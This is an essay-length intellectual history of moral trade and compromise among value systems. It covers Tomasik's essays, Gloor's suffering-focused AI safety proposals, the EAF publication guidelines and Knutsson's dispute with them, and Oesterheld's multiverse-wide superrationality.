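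Trade achieves much less between groups that each want as much as possible of something very specific, like the faction that wants only paperclips and the one that wants only staples. Having similar values doesn't necessarily help. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

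A deal may also be easier to reach now than later. People with modest wants might be satisfied with little if everyone bargained now, but once they are rich, their remaining wants may be limitless. This is another argument against Tomasik's advice to hold out for better terms.

Forethought's 2026 article on early agreements adds a kind of moral trade that is possible only while people are uncertain. Ava wants to do good only if there are objective moral facts, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on this. Suppose each has $100 and thinks there is a 50% chance that such facts exist. They agree that an AI they both trust will study the question. Ben will pay Ava $50 if the AI finds that there are moral facts, and Ava will pay Ben $60 if it finds that there aren't. Since Ava counts money for doing good as worthless if there are no moral facts, the agreement raises its expected value to her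 from $50 to $75. Ben's expected wealth rises from $100 to $105. The difficulty is agreeing on an arbiter and on what would count as an answer.

These possibilities made MacAskill more hopeful. He had put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10%. He and Moorhouse still see serious obstacles. If a few people hold all the power, the best moral views may have no supporters among them. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, even if the minority would have paid for them.

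Suffering reducers have less reason for optimism. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if people carry out even a modest number of threats, a mostly great future is unlikely on any view that gives bad things much more weight than good ones. They recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy. This division would suit Tomasik's immortal egoist better than suffering reducers, who also need limits on what others do with the rest.

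## Up to 2016: persuasion, space colonisation and AI safety under a policy of cooperation

Suffering reducers who want to limit what others do with the future could bargain for those limits or try to change what others want. In his 2013 essay on gains from trade, Tomasik asked whether persuasion is compatible with compromise.

Tomasik's example was an activist who argues against the death penalty. If each convert only moves one supporter from the other side to hers, society as a whole gains nothing. But if people change their minds because her arguments are good, they end up better informed, which most people want. He thought which of these happens depends on her methods. Facts, logic and clear thought experiments help an open-minded listener, much as everyone in a college seminar benefits from the others' comments. Deceptive images, ominous music and smears just transfer power, and they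 harm the people they convert. He compared this to a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people, which Gandhi would refuse because he doesn't want to become a killer.

The distinction also limits Ord's idea of cancelling opposed campaigns. Cancelling suits lobbies that rely on underhanded methods, but lobbies whose arguments improve the debate may do better to continue, even if neither side gains supporters overall.

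The listener decides which methods of persuasion are legitimate, and some listeners accept none. Tomasik conceded that even good arguments would technically harm a farmer who believes in slavery and doesn't want to change his mind. He suggested that opponents of slavery could give the farmer something he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in return for permission to persuade him.

This treatment leaves out the people whose side the convert abandons. Suppose honest argument wins over enough deep ecologists to cut their side's chance of beating the animal welfarists from 80% to 50%. On the curve of possible deals used earlier, Nash's solution then gives the remaining ecologists about 63 points instead of 89. They may value informed debate, but probably not enough to make up for that loss. Honest persuasion can therefore both help the listener and shift power between the two sides. Tomasik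 partly allowed for this when he wrote that moral discourse may benefit everybody less than work on the theory and institutions of compromise.

### Disagreements about facts

Tomasik expected factual disagreements to be easier to resolve than conflicts of values, because the truth is the same for everyone. Each person starts with assumptions that depend on their genes and upbringing. He argued that if neither of two people has reason to think their own background was a better guide to the truth, both should move towards a common starting point. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that ideal reasoners who share a starting point and know each other's conclusions can't keep disagreeing. Tomasik admitted that real people lack the time to converge completely, and that many reject this way of thinking about belief.

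Tomasik also saw a reason not to give way to someone who won't do the same. Suppose Alice thinks there are about 180 countries in the world and Bob thinks there are about 210. If both gave way, they would settle on 195, the number of independent states that the US State Department recognises. But if Alice won't change her estimate and they make joint decisions by averaging, Bob's move to 195 would make his own estimate right but the joint figure 187.5. If he stays at 210, the joint figure is 195. Tomasik called this an epistemic prisoner's dilemma and said it was one reason he sometimes made stronger statements than he believed.

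The example actually supports the conclusion that Bob should believe 195 but enter 210 in the average. He can do that honestly if he tells Alice why. If he pretends to believe 210, he runs the risks that Tomasik described in his essay on honesty.

The tactic also works only if both people are aiming at the same figure. Suppose that, after talking, Alice's best guess is 185 and Bob's is 205. If Bob enters 210, Alice has to enter 160 to make the average 185. Bob then has to enter 250 to make it 205, Alice responds with 120, and soon both are entering figures far from what they believe.

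Tomasik thought two altruists should be able to escape the dilemma, since both want the right answer. Enemies, however, may not want to resolve their disagreements. For example, if a terrorist group and the American government settled a dispute about the best way to make a dirty bomb, the government would be worse off.

Tomasik did not want altruists to agree about everything either, because groups that try different approaches learn faster. But he wanted everyone to defer to the shared judgement when one group acting alone could undo everyone else's restraint, a problem Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each take some harmful step, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An attempt by a few suffering reducers to stop humanity from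 spreading into space would be such a case.

### The exchange over space

Tomasik's own view of colonisation was bleak. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, an essay on his website, he compared a spacefaring civilisation to the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on one child's misery. He thought the comparison was too favourable to colonisation, and that safeguards could never make the risk of terrible outcomes low enough.

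In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) nevertheless proposed that suffering reducers let others pursue their dreams of space in exchange for stronger safety measures. He kept revising the essay until 2019. The 2014 essay on being nice, now on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, ends by applying to both sides its rule of helping other value systems when doing so requires little sacrifice. It concludes that suffering reducers should accept colonisation so long as its supporters work harder to reduce the suffering it entails, and that the supporters should concentrate on making colonisation humane and well governed instead of more likely.

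An example with invented numbers shows when both sides gain from compromise. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of colonising space, and determined opposition from suffering reducers could lower this to 49.9%. This would reduce expected suffering in space by 0.2%. If they dropped their opposition in exchange for safeguards that prevented 1% of that suffering, they would achieve five times as much. Supporters of colonisation should accept if the safeguards reduce the value they see in a colonised future by less than 0.2%. A small group therefore gives up very little by dropping its opposition, but it can't ask for much in return.

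The bargain would also be hard to keep. Nobody can make a binding agreement on behalf of either side, and suffering reducers would have to give up their opposition long before anyone built the safeguards. Tomasik's "so long as" makes their acceptance conditional, but a group that can't stop colonisation loses little leverage by accepting it and gains little by later withdrawing that acceptance. Supporters of colonisation may not even notice the concession.

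It would help if the supporters had reasons of their own to make the future more humane. In *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, first published in September 2016, Althaus and Gloor (2019) pointed out that humanity could survive without creating a utopia. They argued that preventing extinction makes a future in space more likely but often does not reliably make it better. They wanted more attention for suffering risks (s-risks), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

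But their definition was very broad. In the edition on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, which they edited in August 2019, it includes an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy ones, and many people would think such a future well worth having. Suffering reducers can expect wider agreement about futures that almost anyone would consider terrible.

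### Agreeing on what to avoid

Gloor looked for that agreement in AI safety. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), he credited Tomasik with the central idea. Gloor argued that a truly good outcome requires four steps to succeed. The right group must build the first AI powerful enough to take control. Its members must also know which values they want, know how to give them to a machine, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 6% of the time. Gloor thought it might be much easier to avoid the worst failures than to get everything right.

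He described several ways AI could cause suffering. Its makers might give it exactly the values they want, but care nothing for unfamiliar minds or want to punish their enemies. In a near miss, an AI might try to fill the universe with happy human-like creatures but have the wrong description of what is good for them. An AI with goals nobody intended might cause suffering as a side effect, for example by running workers that can suffer or by simulating evolution in detail.

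Gloor called measures "fail-safe" if they reduce the suffering an AI causes when control fails. One was to concentrate safety research on whichever approach to AI would fail most horribly. Another was to use harmless goals in early experiments, in case a system unexpectedly became superintelligent. A third was to give an AI a simple, modest backup goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain safety tests. He wrote that these measures were good, or at worst "unobjectionable", from the perspective of nearly all other value systems.

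This is plausible for the harmless goals, but the backup goal could be controversial. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, worth 100 points, and a 10% chance of a near miss, while anything else is worth 0. The backup goal replaces every near miss with an outcome worth 0, but it also replaces 2% of the successes by mistake, which loses 1 point on average. Somebody who scores a near miss at −50 would want the backup, because preventing near misses gains them 5 points on average, but somebody who scores it at −5 would gain only half a point and prefer to go without. Gloor recognised that it would be difficult to choose safety tests that people with different values could all accept.

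People could disagree even more about Gloor's suggestion to steer uncontrolled AI away from goals that are easy to satisfy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to spend resources on anything else, but an AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip has no better use for a galaxy than computations that might help keep the paperclip safe, and some of these might involve suffering. However, Shulman expected AIs with easily satisfied goals to prefer a deal with humans to a fight, so people who mainly want humanity to survive may prefer the kind of AI that Gloor wanted to avoid. Gloor acknowledged in a footnote that such AIs might be easier to compromise with.

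Gloor also considered an AI whose makers want as much happiness as possible. He thought that if it took suffering reducers' wishes into account, it might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause while creating at most, say, 15% less happiness. But in a power-weighted bargain, makers who have a 98% chance of winning and aren't risk-averse would give up at most 2% of the happiness. So either the safeguards against suffering have to reduce happiness by much less than 15%, or the makers have to care about suffering enough to accept most of the loss without a bargain.

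People can agree that the worst futures are terrible and still disagree about how much of a good future to risk to prevent them. The shared aim of preventing them is still useful because it gives suffering reducers something to offer AI researchers besides opposition. Gloor explained that FRI had previously spent too much effort on whether AI safety as a whole reduces suffering. Once it divided the field into parts, it could support the parts that helped. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) presented preventing s-risks to an academic audience as a common interest of many value systems.

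Gloor originally suggested in the subtitle of the 2016 report that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention". The later edition is still dated June 2016, but it has CLR's name on it and the milder subtitle "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

By then FRI described its approach as cooperative. Gloor wrote in its mission statement that the institute looked for "effective, robust and cooperative strategies" to avoid dystopian futures. The surviving copy is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2016 or later, because he named AI safety mechanisms aimed at preventing astronomical suffering as one of the most promising interventions so far. He described international cooperation and differential intellectual progress, the subjects of Tomasik's essays from 2013, as areas where other promising interventions "might be found".

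### A bargain over what to write

In 2019 FRI and its parent organisation, EAF, applied this policy to their own publications. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) asked writers concerned with suffering to do less to promote the idea that the future will probably contain more bad than good. They feared that somebody who believed this, and also ignored common-sense morality and everyone else's views, might try to cause human extinction. They argued that such an attempt would probably fail or backfire, could increase suffering, and would make others distrust the whole movement.

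Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about practical ways to prevent s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. Authors who discussed that question should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the arguments against their own position. The guidelines' reading list includes Tomasik's two main essays on cooperation. Vollmer and colleagues expected large gains, such as joint retreats with leading AI researchers and better access to donors. If honesty and cooperation conflicted, they wanted authors to choose honesty.

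Other organisations received matching advice. Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked writers who hope for a great future to acknowledge that humanity might survive and create a great deal of suffering, and to make clear when their argument assumes that future lives will be good on average. If they felt comfortable and had a receptive audience, they could also discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms. Beckstead worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker. It endorsed his guidelines, as did 80,000 Hours, MIRI, Ord, Shulman and others.

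Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked for FRI, objected strongly. Knutsson (2019) argued that EAF was privately encouraging researchers, including university employees like him, to keep quiet about an idea in moral philosophy. He quoted a message in which Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, wrote that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Torges thought this was worthwhile because EAF could now comment on widely read texts, including a forthcoming book by Ord. In another message, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. Knutsson then left FRI's list of affiliates.

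The Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF $1 million in July 2019, the same month Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. Knutsson asked whether part of the grant's purpose was to silence pessimistic views, and said he had gathered from an EAF manager that it might not have been made without the guidelines. In the exchange Knutsson published in November 2019, he asked Torges whether the grant depended on the guidelines, and Torges declined to answer. Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its public description of the grant.

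In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned this grant as an example. That doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. Knutsson's account of the motives is an inference.

EAF published both sets of guidelines in December 2019. It admitted that it had not asked for feedback systematically enough and should have published the full text sooner.

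A commenter on EAF's announcement thought the exchange favoured people who hope for a great future. The commenter argued that they already have reason to worry about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it, whereas suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values. In Tomasik's example, this would be like Bob moving from 210 to 195 while Alice moved only from 180 to 183. EAF replied that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and honesty, that balanced arguments are more convincing, and that most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter then accepted that the exchange might be fair.

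Whether suffering reducers conceded too much depends on which of their aims matters most. EAF could point to the grant, changes to popular texts about the long-term future, and a workshop with 21 researchers from leading AI labs and institutes. These benefits mainly helped research on s-risks. As the commenter noted, someone who thinks persuading people to accept suffering-focused ethics is more important could reasonably see the agreement as a loss.

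The agreement also shows why concessions about speech often go unnoticed, since people don't see the articles an author decides not to write. The organisations exchanged written guidelines, which let them see what each was offering. But they circulated the guidelines privately, so some people first heard of the arrangement from Knutsson's criticism. According to EAF, some readers of an earlier post didn't realise that the other side had made promises too.

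Tomasik's view of persuasion counts against the broadest parts of EAF's guidelines. If good arguments benefit open-minded listeners, discouraging philosophers from presenting them deprives those listeners of that benefit. The risk of violence can justify care about how authors write, and Knutsson himself thought it would be fine to warn a professor about extremists. But that risk is a weaker reason to avoid discussing whether the future will be good.

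### Cooperation since the guidelines

EAF had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) postponed the reassessment by a few months in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, then extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022 in *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. CLR also reported that much of its research remained unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, so its reticence was not only a concession to other value systems.

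Suffering-focused writers continue to recommend cooperation. Magnus Vinding did so in 2020, but he also warned against cooperating too much, and this warning applies well to a small group that depends on larger ones for money. The *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists stable political institutions that make compromise easier as one of the broad ways to reduce these risks. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) made relationships with AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes CLR's main focus for the year, because many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on them.

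The conflict over survival and space colonisation remains. Knutsson, by then affiliated with the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers extinction and astronomical suffering together in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase the other.

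## 2017: from compromise on Earth to cooperation across the multiverse

Most of Tomasik's reasons for helping other value systems work only if somebody can see what you do and respond to it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) offered a reason that could apply even to agents who will never affect each other in any way. He combined an unorthodox view of rational choice with a popular hypothesis in cosmology, that the universe extends far beyond the part we can observe.

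### A game for twenty players

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *Scientific American* in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply with C or D, without communicating. A player who replies C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who replies D gets $5. Each player cares only about her own money.

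If *m* of the others reply C, a player gets 2*m* dollars by replying C and 2*m* + 5 by replying D. Replying D therefore always pays $5 more, whatever the others do. But if everyone replies D, each gets only $5, and if everyone replies C, each gets 19 × 2 = $38. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, and because they play it only once, they can't reward or punish each other later.

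Suppose Hofstadter adds in the letter that he picked the players because they think alike about such problems. In the extreme case, the other 19 are exact copies of you in identical circumstances. They will give the same reply as you, so you can only get $38 or $5, and you should choose C. The same seems true of near-copies who differ only in a childhood memory or in how well they play basketball. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. He compared it to arithmetic, where schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choosing the answer, and everyone who reasons correctly gets the same result.

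Replying C gives you evidence about the other letters, though it doesn't influence them, because the reasoning that led you to C has probably led similar people there too. If each other player is more likely by *d* to have replied C when you do, then by replying C you give up $5 but can expect 19 × 2 × *d* = 38*d* dollars more from the others. C is therefore better whenever *d* is more than about 13 percentage points, so the evidence needn't be conclusive.

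With only two players, the similarity has to be greater. In Tomasik's university fair, a club that helps with the general work loses 10 points and its rival gains 12.5. In a single fair, helping would be worthwhile if it made the rival's help at least 80 percentage points more likely, since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. In the repeated version, the chance of another fair also had to be at least 0.8. The threshold is the same because similarity, like the prospect of future fairs, connects a club's own help with the help it can expect from its rival.

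### The step to distant agents

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any universe, or collection of universes, large enough to contain a great many civilisations that can't reach each other, so an infinite universe would count. Some inhabitants of those civilisations probably think about these dilemmas much as we do. He argues that they needn't want the same things, because a theory of rational choice covers how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. He notes, for example, that Tomasik and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that decisions should take account of more than their causal effects, but have very different values.

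If you cared only about reducing suffering and lived in a world where little of it was left, you could reduce it slightly further, which would be worth 1 to you, or create a happy society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Somewhere else, a lover of art might live in a world already full of interesting things but also of wars and blood sports. She could relieve a great deal of suffering at little sacrifice to her own aims. If she reasons as you do, your decision to help is evidence that she will help too. Oesterheld called this idea multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

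The argument for cooperation across the multiverse applies only to agents who care about what happens in places they can't reach. They must also be able to find out roughly what the other agents want, and have some way to provide it.

To show how much help the idea could justify, he works through an idealised case with *n* agents whose choices match perfectly and whose goals neither help nor hinder one another. Each agent can produce a benefit of size *b_u* for her own values, or a benefit of size *b_other* for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all choose the first option, each gets *b_u*. If they all choose the second, each has a *k*/*n* chance of being helped by any given agent, so she expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b_other*, or *k* × *b_other*. Helping others is therefore better when *k* × *b_other* exceeds *b_u*.

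The number of agents does not affect the result, and one's own values get no priority. With *k* = 1, an agent should give up 10 units for herself to provide 11 to a stranger. Tomasik had accepted such a generous rule only for an imaginary world in which people could transfer value freely and enforce every bargain, whereas here perfect correlation replaces enforcement.

### Two doubts about the argument

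Many philosophers would reject the argument at the first step. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent considers only what her choice would cause. The other 19 players have written their letters or will write them regardless of hers, so she gets $5 more by replying D. If she is similar to them, her cooperation would be evidence that they cooperate too, but causal decision theory doesn't count that as a reason to cooperate.

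Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing than those for it, but acknowledges that no experiment could settle the dispute. If you cooperate with your copy and win, a causal decision theorist will reply that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you could have won more. He also cites a survey of professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem, which is roughly equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. About 30% gave the answer that causal decision theory recommends and 20% gave the opposite one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with causal decision theory.

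He also argues that someone who isn't certain of causal decision theory should give the alternative some weight. And if a causal theorist learns that somebody will copy her tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, she should commit now to cooperating, because this will cause the copies to cooperate. But the commitment would extend only to later versions of her, not to distant civilisations. If quantum events constantly split the universe, those versions would include ones in other branches, but most would presumably share her values, so she would have little to trade with them.

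The other doubt is whether real agents are similar enough to us for their decisions to correlate with ours. Oesterheld grants that 99.99% of agents might not correlate with us at all, but argues that the rest are numerous enough to matter. If our cooperation raises each of a billion agents' probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

Large numbers don't help by themselves, because they also mean more agents who want help. Suppose cooperating means giving up 10 units to provide 12 to someone else. If all billion agents have different values and each cooperator helps one at random, those 10 million extra cooperators give any given agent only 0.12 units on average, far less than the 10 she gave up.

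The argument is stronger if many agents share each set of values. Suppose there are 100 value systems with 10 million adherents each, and each cooperator helps one of the other 99. Your cooperation is evidence of about 100,000 extra acts of help for your values, worth 1.2 million units. It is also evidence that about 100,000 agents who share your values have each given up 10 units to help others, a loss of 1 million. Cooperation is worthwhile on balance, although each correlation is only 1%.

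But if agents who share your values resemble you twice as closely, your cooperation makes each of them 2% more likely to cooperate. The loss then rises to 2 million, and it is better to defect. In a very large universe, weak correlations are therefore less of a problem than agents correlating much more strongly with others who share their values. Oesterheld raises this possibility but leaves it for further research.

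### Reciprocity, contact and checking

Tomasik advised suffering reducers to stop helping groups that didn't reciprocate. Oesterheld argues that the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. He imagines a long list of players, each of whom can give $5 to the next player on the list or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped her. But if the players reason alike and don't know their positions, each should expect the player before her to do as she does, so she should expect to get $5 if she gives and only $2 if she doesn't.

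Multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) gives the strong a reason to help the weak. Oesterheld's example is an advanced civilisation that discovers a primitive one and could safely destroy it for its resources. In Tomasik's hardest case, a faction that has won the race for AGI similarly has no rival left to punish it for breaking a promise. MSR would still give that faction a reason to respect the losers' values, because doing so would be evidence that winners elsewhere are respecting the faction's own values. But the faction would have to accept superrationality and care about what happens in places it will never see.

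This kind of cooperation can break down if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody behind her, so she keeps her $2. The second realises this and keeps hers, and so on along the list, just as cooperation unravels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Oesterheld proposes that agents commit to cooperating before they learn their positions, or act as though they had.

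He lets agents withhold help only from those who don't cooperate superrationally, because no cooperator has to fear this rule. But the rule also excludes young children and animals, whose interests then count only if superrational agents care about them. Similarly, a power-weighted bargain protects animals only if people with power care about them.

Tomasik's congress for the Virgo Supercluster would have needed about 110 million years for each round of negotiations. Oesterheld's agents exchange no messages, so they have to guess what the others want. He suggests starting with human values and asking which of them biological and cultural evolution would produce elsewhere. Few aliens can care about the Bible or the United States, for example, but many probably care about the welfare of others. This is a weak basis for detailed decisions, since we know of only one inhabited planet. He would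 leave much of the work to our descendants and to future AI systems, which may understand distant agents' values better.

According to Oesterheld, an agent who only pretends to help has evidence that agents like her are pretending too, so only sincere help is useful. Agents therefore don't have to check whether the others have kept their side of the deal, and their honesty doesn't depend on the risk of being caught.

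A version of Ord's problem of counterfactual trust remains. Victoria gains from her deal with Paul only if he would otherwise have kept eating meat. A superrational agent likewise gains only to the extent that distant agents are more likely to help if it helps than if it doesn't, and unlike Victoria, it can't ask them about their plans.

### How much each value system counts

Distant agents can't negotiate over the many possible deals, so they need to arrive at the same compromise independently. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which measure numerically how much each agent values an outcome. He relies on a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if a compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum. But the theorem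 doesn't determine the weights, and an agent could meet its condition by giving all the weight to herself.

Oesterheld argued against favouring one's own values even slightly. Suppose two agents in symmetrical situations can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If each counts her own units as worth 20% more than the other's, both will take 10, although each would have got 11 if both had given. He was moderately confident that biased weights always waste some of the possible gain, but had no proof.

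Equal weights also have problems. There is no natural unit for comparing one agent's utility with another's, and a millionaire who gave equal weight to a beggar's wishes would devote half her resources to them and receive little in return. Oesterheld therefore wants weights that give every participant the same expected gain from the compromise. He adds that the gains should probably be proportional to the resources each value system contributes, and later writes that a superrational billionaire's interests would count for orders of magnitude more than a superrational beggar's.

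So power still counts, although Oesterheld rejects bias towards one's own values. Tomasik means the chance of winning a fight, while Oesterheld means something closer to the ability to help. Oesterheld also counts the resources of all superrational agents with the same values, wherever they live. Suffering reducers could therefore have more or less weight than their small numbers on Earth suggest, and nobody knows which.

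Tomasik's proposal for blending values can give a side less than it could expect from fighting. This happened to the welfarists, who got 12.5 points when they had a fifth of the power and a fifth of the weight. Setting the weights by the gains they produce avoids this problem. Equal gains would give the welfarists about 30.6 points, which requires a weight of about 38%. But Oesterheld concedes that sometimes no weights make everyone better off, and that he hasn't found the right formula.

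His approach also gives a familiar problem a new form. Two agents will each control a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't yet know which. One values a unit of strawberry at 2 and a unit of vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can take one unit of cake for herself or send 1.2 units to the other. If both take their own cake, each has an expected value of 1.5. If they instead agree that whoever prefers the flavour gets all the cake, that agent receives 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to her, and the other gets nothing. Each then has an expected value of 2.2.

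Once the machine turns out to make vanilla, the strawberry lover would do better to go back on the plan, and no court can hold her to it. Fearon's rising state likewise does better to demand more once it is strong. Oesterheld answers that a rational agent should stick to what she would have committed to before she knew the outcome, which he calls being updateless. Without the enforcer that causal cooperation needs, this kind of cooperation depends on agents who keep their promises after learning that they are on the losing side.

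### What carried over

The aim of the proposal is familiar from Tomasik's essays. Oesterheld writes that if everyone is friendly to other value systems, "we can expect to harvest gains from compromise". Part of his practical advice closely matches the rule in Tomasik's 2014 essay that one should help other value systems when this takes little sacrifice and not harm them for a small gain. Oesterheld omits Tomasik's condition that you stop when the other side defects, because MSR doesn't depend on the other side's response.

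Some of the illustrations are the same too. Both men quote Ord's 2008 proposal that opposing charities cancel part of their spending. Tomasik's paperclip and staple factions become a queen and a king who rule separate universes and have 100 tons of steel each. As in Tomasik's version, neither can gain by cooperating.

Oesterheld also extends the image of politics as a tug-of-war. Suppose you care more than most people about suffering, and your civilisation's concern for it is average. If you campaign for more concern about suffering at the expense of nature or happiness, that is evidence that people elsewhere who care less than average are pulling the other way. The efforts cancel out, and all of you could have worked on something else. He makes an exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average among superrational agents, because it may be worthwhile to pull those values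 back towards the average.

Oesterheld asks suffering reducers for a larger concession than Tomasik did. Tomasik thought honest moral persuasion could benefit listeners and so had a place in a policy of compromise. Oesterheld still favours moral reflection, but thinks suffering reducers should not shift an average society towards their own priorities. He gives strong priority to preventing suffering himself, so he is arguing against his own side's interests as people usually understand them.

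He was similarly careful about the deep ecologists. He admitted he was tempted to think they would support intervention in nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer, and so to count intervention as something they "really" want. But he didn't want environmentalists to decide that he would love untouched nature if he spent more time contemplating it. A compromise has to include the values people actually hold, or would come to hold through a process they accept.

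On AI, he took up Gloor's idea of fail-safe measures because many value systems could support them, but he doubted that they would be a top priority.

### Why distant cooperation favours cooperation here

In the paper's summary, Oesterheld lists promoting causal cooperation first among the practical implications. He means the older kind of cooperation, in which people respond to what others do. His example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people on Earth who have never heard of MSR. He assumes that their value systems are equally common across the multiverse and that the result affects nobody else's values.

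| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Value to a superrational outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Even if the outsider cares about neither player's goals, distant agents who share those goals may be able to help hers, so she adds the two payoffs together. Each player who switches from defecting to cooperating raises the total by 1, which gives her a reason to persuade either of them. In a footnote, Oesterheld refers readers to Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* and Axelrod's book on the evolution of cooperation for ways to do so.

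If player 1 accepts MSR, he should also use the last column, which makes cooperation his better choice even in a single round. But in a repeated game, player 2 could exploit him by defecting every time. Because player 1 prefers 4 per round to 3, he may still have to punish defection. So something like Tit for Tat still applies, although for a different reason.

Oesterheld warns that persuading only one player to cooperate can do harm in other games. If a lone cooperator got −3 and the defector 3, the total would be 0, less than the 2 when both defect. Cooperation may also harm outsiders. He considers the argument that peace between nuclear powers could disappoint distant agents who prefer the kind of society that survivors of a nuclear war would build, but finds it fragile.

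A more serious worry for suffering reducers is that peace makes space colonisation more likely. Multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) somewhat weakens this reason to oppose peace, because suffering reducers would also have to take into account the wishes of superrational agents who want civilisations to spread.

### Between people on Earth

Oesterheld thinks superrationality rarely applies between people, so it may not solve the one-shot dilemmas that troubled Tomasik, including the race for AGI. There are few of us compared with the population of a multiverse, so our effects on each other matter more than the evidence our choices give about what others will choose. We also know a good deal about how other people behave, and that knowledge breaks the correlation between our choices and theirs. If a reliable informant tells you that 18 of the other 19 players in the donation game will defect,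 you learn almost nothing new about them from your own choice.

He makes a similar point in his section of the 2014 essay on being nice, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. Some writers argue that saving a stranger from drowning makes it more likely that others would save you. But you may already know what people think about at such moments, and it has nothing to do with superrationality.

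The evidence on how people reason is mixed. When Hofstadter ran a donation game with his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. The cooperators whom Oesterheld quotes weren't thinking superrationally. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Oesterheld also cites results from a prisoner's dilemma experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. Players defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected and 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know. Superrationality would predict this pattern, because a player's choice is evidence about the other's choice only while the other's choice is unknown. The usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld leans towards the view that people have no strong superrational intuitions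 in everyday life.

People seldom need superrationality to cooperate, because they usually meet again and successful strategies such as Tit for Tat begin by cooperating. The case for compromise between movements, governments and rival AI developers therefore still rests mostly on the older arguments from repetition, reputation and enforceable bargains, with all their weaknesses. Artificial agents could be an exception, since Oesterheld expects the decisions of two AIs built on the same decision theory to correlate more strongly than those of two humans.

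MSR could still indirectly change how a suffering reducer treats environmentalists on Earth. She would respect their wishes for the sake of superrational agents elsewhere who share those wishes and care about what happens on Earth.

### How much the proposal owed to the earlier essays

Oesterheld wrote in his acknowledgements that he came up with the idea after a conversation with Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse. He discussed it extensively with Gloor, Shulman and Tomasik before writing the paper. He also thanked Lucius Caviola, whose discussion with Tomasik had inspired the 2013 essay on gains from trade. The proposal clearly came out of the same circle, but the acknowledgements don't show which ideas came from whom. Tomasik had drawn heavily on Shulman, so Oesterheld could have learned some of the same ideas from Shulman directly.

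The shared examples suggest that Tomasik's essay influenced Oesterheld's paper. But Tomasik kept revising the essay until February 2018, six months after the paper appeared, so the surviving text can't prove that Tomasik used each example first. The footnote that cites *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* is firmer evidence, though it concerns only one piece of practical advice. Oesterheld's bibliography has no entry for Tomasik, and his section on related work mentions none of FRI's essays on compromise.

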